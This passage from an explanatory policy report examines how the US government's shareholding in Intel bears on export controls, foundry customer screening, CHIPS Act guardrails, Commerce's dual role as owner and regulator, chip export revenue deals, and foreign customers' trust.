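| Shares in Rapidus | Designs that customers bring to Rapidus | Persuade Rapidus to refuse designs without the feature | Designers can go to TSMC |
| Purchase contract | Chips the government buys | Pay for the feature | Few smuggled chips would have it |
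| Chip Security Act | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | Pass the act and choose a mechanism | Commerce could settle for audits |

### Refusing a customer that acts for someone else

Suppose a small Chinese design company asks Intel's foundry to make a powerful processor. It says the chip is for its own servers, but the real buyer is Huawei. Huawei is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so it cannot receive certain goods without a licence. If Intel knows Huawei is the buyer and ships the chips without a licence, it breaks the law. American export rules count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so Intel could not protect itself by choosing not to ask who the buyer is.

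The US Commerce Department tightened its export rules for foundries in January 2025, three months after TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor. Before then, a foundry could often rely on what a designer said about a chip's performance. Now it must assume that a processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, which needs a licence before it can go to China.

A foundry can set that assumption aside if Commerce has approved or authorized the designer. It can also do so if it packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can give the same confirmation. If the small Chinese designer wanted a chip with 50 billion transistors and had no approval, Intel would have to apply for a licence even if it believed the story about the servers.

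The rule also requires foundries to collect information about some designers and report it to the government. This information is closer to what an export official needs than anything Commerce can demand as an Intel shareholder.

None of this depends on who owns the foundry. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American equipment or software, which include TSMC's and would include Rapidus's. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the chip that ended up with Huawei, because penalties can reach twice the value of the sales. The Taiwanese government's shares and board seat did not exempt TSMC.

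A shareholder could still ask a foundry to be stricter than the law requires, for example by refusing every new Chinese chip designer. Intel's board could probably defend such a policy as a way to avoid fines. But China also punishes companies that voluntarily cut off Chinese businesses. In February 2025 it blacklisted PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. Intel has a large packaging plant in Chengdu and could face the same treatment. It would have a better defense if a legal order required the policy.

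### What the grant conditions forbid

The guardrail provisions that survived in Intel's grant contract mostly concern factories and technology in China. They come from the CHIPS Act and apply for ten years from the date of the award. During that time, Intel may not significantly expand its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Under Commerce's rules, expansion includes building a new factory or adding space that raises an existing factory's capacity by more than 5 percent.

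There are exceptions for older technology. A company can build a new plant in China for processors at 28 nanometres or above if at least 85 percent of the plant's output goes into products used there. Intel could not build a leading-edge factory in China under either rule.

A second provision bars Intel from knowingly engaging in joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern if the technology raises national security concerns. Such entities include companies on the Entity List and companies in which the Chinese state or other Chinese owners hold at least 25 percent of the votes. If Intel breaks either provision, Commerce can reclaim the whole award.

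The guardrails do not forbid Intel from selling chips to these companies. If the small Chinese designer placed its order with an Intel factory in Arizona, Intel would not be expanding in China or doing joint research, so only export law would restrict the order.

The contract's separate bar on prohibited persons and foreign entities of concern is unlikely to restrict whom Intel can sell to. Even if the bar applied to customers, Intel's August 2025 amendment limits it to the "period of performance", which had probably ended by the time Intel received the money.

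The amendment also removed a check on compliance. Article 6 of the Intel grant agreement contained assurances on subjects including sanctions and export controls. Under the amendment, this article does not apply to Intel's request for the final $5.695 billion. Intel still had to obey export law, but it did not have to repeat its assurances to get the money.

### An owner that is also the regulator

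The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, decides on licences and fines companies that break the rules. Lutnick oversees both the shareholding and the bureau. An export regulator sometimes has to stop sales that an investor would usually want.

The conflict is weaker for fines than it appears. If the bureau fined Intel $1 billion, the government would receive the full amount but bear only about 6 percent of the cost through its shares. It would lose money overall only if the news cut the value of its holding by more than $1 billion. At the late November price of $57.40, Intel's share price would have to drop about 6 percent, which is possible after a serious export case.

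Refusing a licence is different because the government receives nothing in return. If a refusal took $1 billion off Intel's market value, the government would lose about $58 million. That is trivial for the federal budget, but officials who have publicly celebrated the investment may care more about the share price than the Treasury does.

Ownership could also make the bureau too strict with other companies. AMD competes with Intel in server processors and needs the bureau's approval to sell AI chips in China. Delaying that approval would help Intel, which the government partly owns. No evidence has emerged that the bureau has favored Intel in this way, but a rejected applicant would have reason to suspect it.

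### Revenue from chip exports

The government has a much larger financial interest in some exports by companies it does not own. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from some sales in China. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 that December, he raised the government's share to 25 percent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips. The government can collect it when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

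The government would collect $250 million on $1 billion of H200 sales. If Intel earned a 20 percent profit on $1 billion of exports, the government's share of that year's profit would be worth less than $12 million. The revenue deals therefore give the government over twenty times as much immediate money from an approved sale as its Intel stake would.

The deals also raised legal objections, because the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration avoided the most direct version of both objections by using an import tariff for the H200. The arrangement now brings in little from the H200 because Nvidia has stopped selling the chip under licence.

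A government that earns money from exports has a reason to approve them even when the security case is doubtful. But officials also wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, so this incentive does not prove that money decided any particular licence.

### Enforcement at a company the government does not own

The most serious allegations about Commerce's enforcement concern Nvidia. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that department investigators had turned to the FBI because their cases had stalled. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators blamed interference from Lutnick and others.

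Other departments have complained too. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) described a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed, a company linked to possible chip smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of security risks, but that Commerce "has the pen".

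Senator Andy Kim said Nvidia's general counsel had testified that the company had direct access to shape export rules before the Commerce Department issued them. Kim also said the lawyer had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify in public on 17 December, and the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena on 3 December in case he does not appear.

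If these accounts are right, the department was slow to act against a company in which the government owns no shares. Lobbying, trade policy and personal ties can weaken enforcement even without a government stake, so selling the Intel stake would not solve the problem.

Commerce's stake in Intel could still make the problem worse. Nvidia is an investor in Intel and plans to buy its processors, so a severe penalty for Nvidia might also lower the value of Commerce's shares.

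### Whether ownership makes a company more careful

Ownership plausibly improves compliance. A scandal at Intel would embarrass the administration more than one at a company it had no connection with. Intel's regular briefings also give Commerce officials more chances to notice a problem, which they can raise without opening a formal investigation.

The best test case so far involves Intel's suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Intel had tested two tools from ACM Research, a Californian equipment maker with much of its business in China, for possible use in its 14A process. The US government had put ACM's units in Shanghai and South Korea on the Entity List a year earlier.

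Intel does not appear to have broken any law. The Entity List restricts what American companies can send to a listed business, but does not generally stop them from buying equipment from that business's parent. Intel said it was not using ACM's tools in production and that it followed US law. Critics worried that Chinese suppliers might learn about Intel's newest process or interfere with the machines.

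A careful owner might have asked Intel to avoid the supplier, or at least to explain the risk before testing the tools. There is no public sign that Commerce did either. It may have raised the matter privately, or known about the tests and considered them safe. But the public learned about the tests from Reuters' sources, so the case gives little support to the idea that a government shareholder watches a company more closely than a regulator would.

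Trump's treatment of Tan suggests the opposite. The government signed the share agreement two weeks after Trump demanded Tan's resignation, with Tan still in charge. Tan may have answered the concerns about his Chinese investments, but outsiders cannot tell whether Trump dropped his objection for that reason or because he had got something valuable.

Governments can reduce such conflicts by assigning ownership and market regulation to different bodies. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommends a clear separation between the two roles. Its advice is for companies the state controls, but the reasoning also applies to smaller holdings.

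Taiwan comes closer than the United States to separating the roles of shareholder and export regulator, because the National Development Fund holds the TSMC shares while the economy ministry handles export permits. Japan gives both roles to METI, which decides how the state votes its Rapidus shares and licenses Japanese exports of sensitive technology. Washington could move the Intel shares to the Treasury, but a president could still tell the export bureau to favour Intel.

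### Trust abroad

Intel warned investors in August 2025 that having the US government as a major shareholder could harm its foreign business. Sales outside the United States made up 76 percent of its 2024 revenue, or about $40 billion. The company said other countries might impose new restrictions on it, for instance under laws on foreign subsidies.

The European Union has such a law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the European Commission examine whether money from a non-EU government gives a company an unfair advantage in a merger or a large public contract. The law counts both grants and share purchases as financial contributions, so Intel's original CHIPS Act money would have counted too. Turning the grants into shares therefore probably added less legal risk in Europe than Intel's warning suggests.

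State ownership may make foreign customers worry more about security. Japan's advisers feared that customers would be wary of a state-controlled foundry. A company buying processors for a foreign ministry also wants to know that nobody can switch them off. Buyers can be suspicious even when the state's shares give it no right to see designs or change products.

In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip designer, and the White House cited the Chinese government's support for the deal as one reason. A foreign government could object to a company partly owned by the US government on the same grounds.

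No government is known to have restricted Intel because of the American stake. The clearest reaction to the idea of US shareholding came from TSMC. In August 2025, while Lutnick was considering stakes in other grant recipients, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC executives had discussed giving back their American subsidies if the government asked for shares. An official told the newspaper that the administration did not plan to seek shares in companies increasing their US investments, as TSMC was.

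China's suspicion of American chips began well before the Intel deal. In October 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity association called for a review of Intel's products, which it said had security flaws and a back door. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, and mentioned American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials later ordered state-backed data centres to avoid foreign AI chips, an order that affected Nvidia and AMD as well as Intel.

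The Chip Security Act may therefore damage Chinese trust in American companies more than the government's Intel shares have. In July 2026 Beijing condemned the group of chip bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The act's tracking requirement would affect every advanced AI chip that American companies sold abroad, whether or not the government owned shares in them.

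Intel's total revenue grew by 21 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so any loss of foreign customers has not stopped its growth. Demand for AI computing may be making up for some losses, and large buyers can take years to change suppliers. Many also lack a good alternative. A European company that avoided Intel's server processors because of the US government's stake would probably buy from AMD, which must follow the same American export laws.
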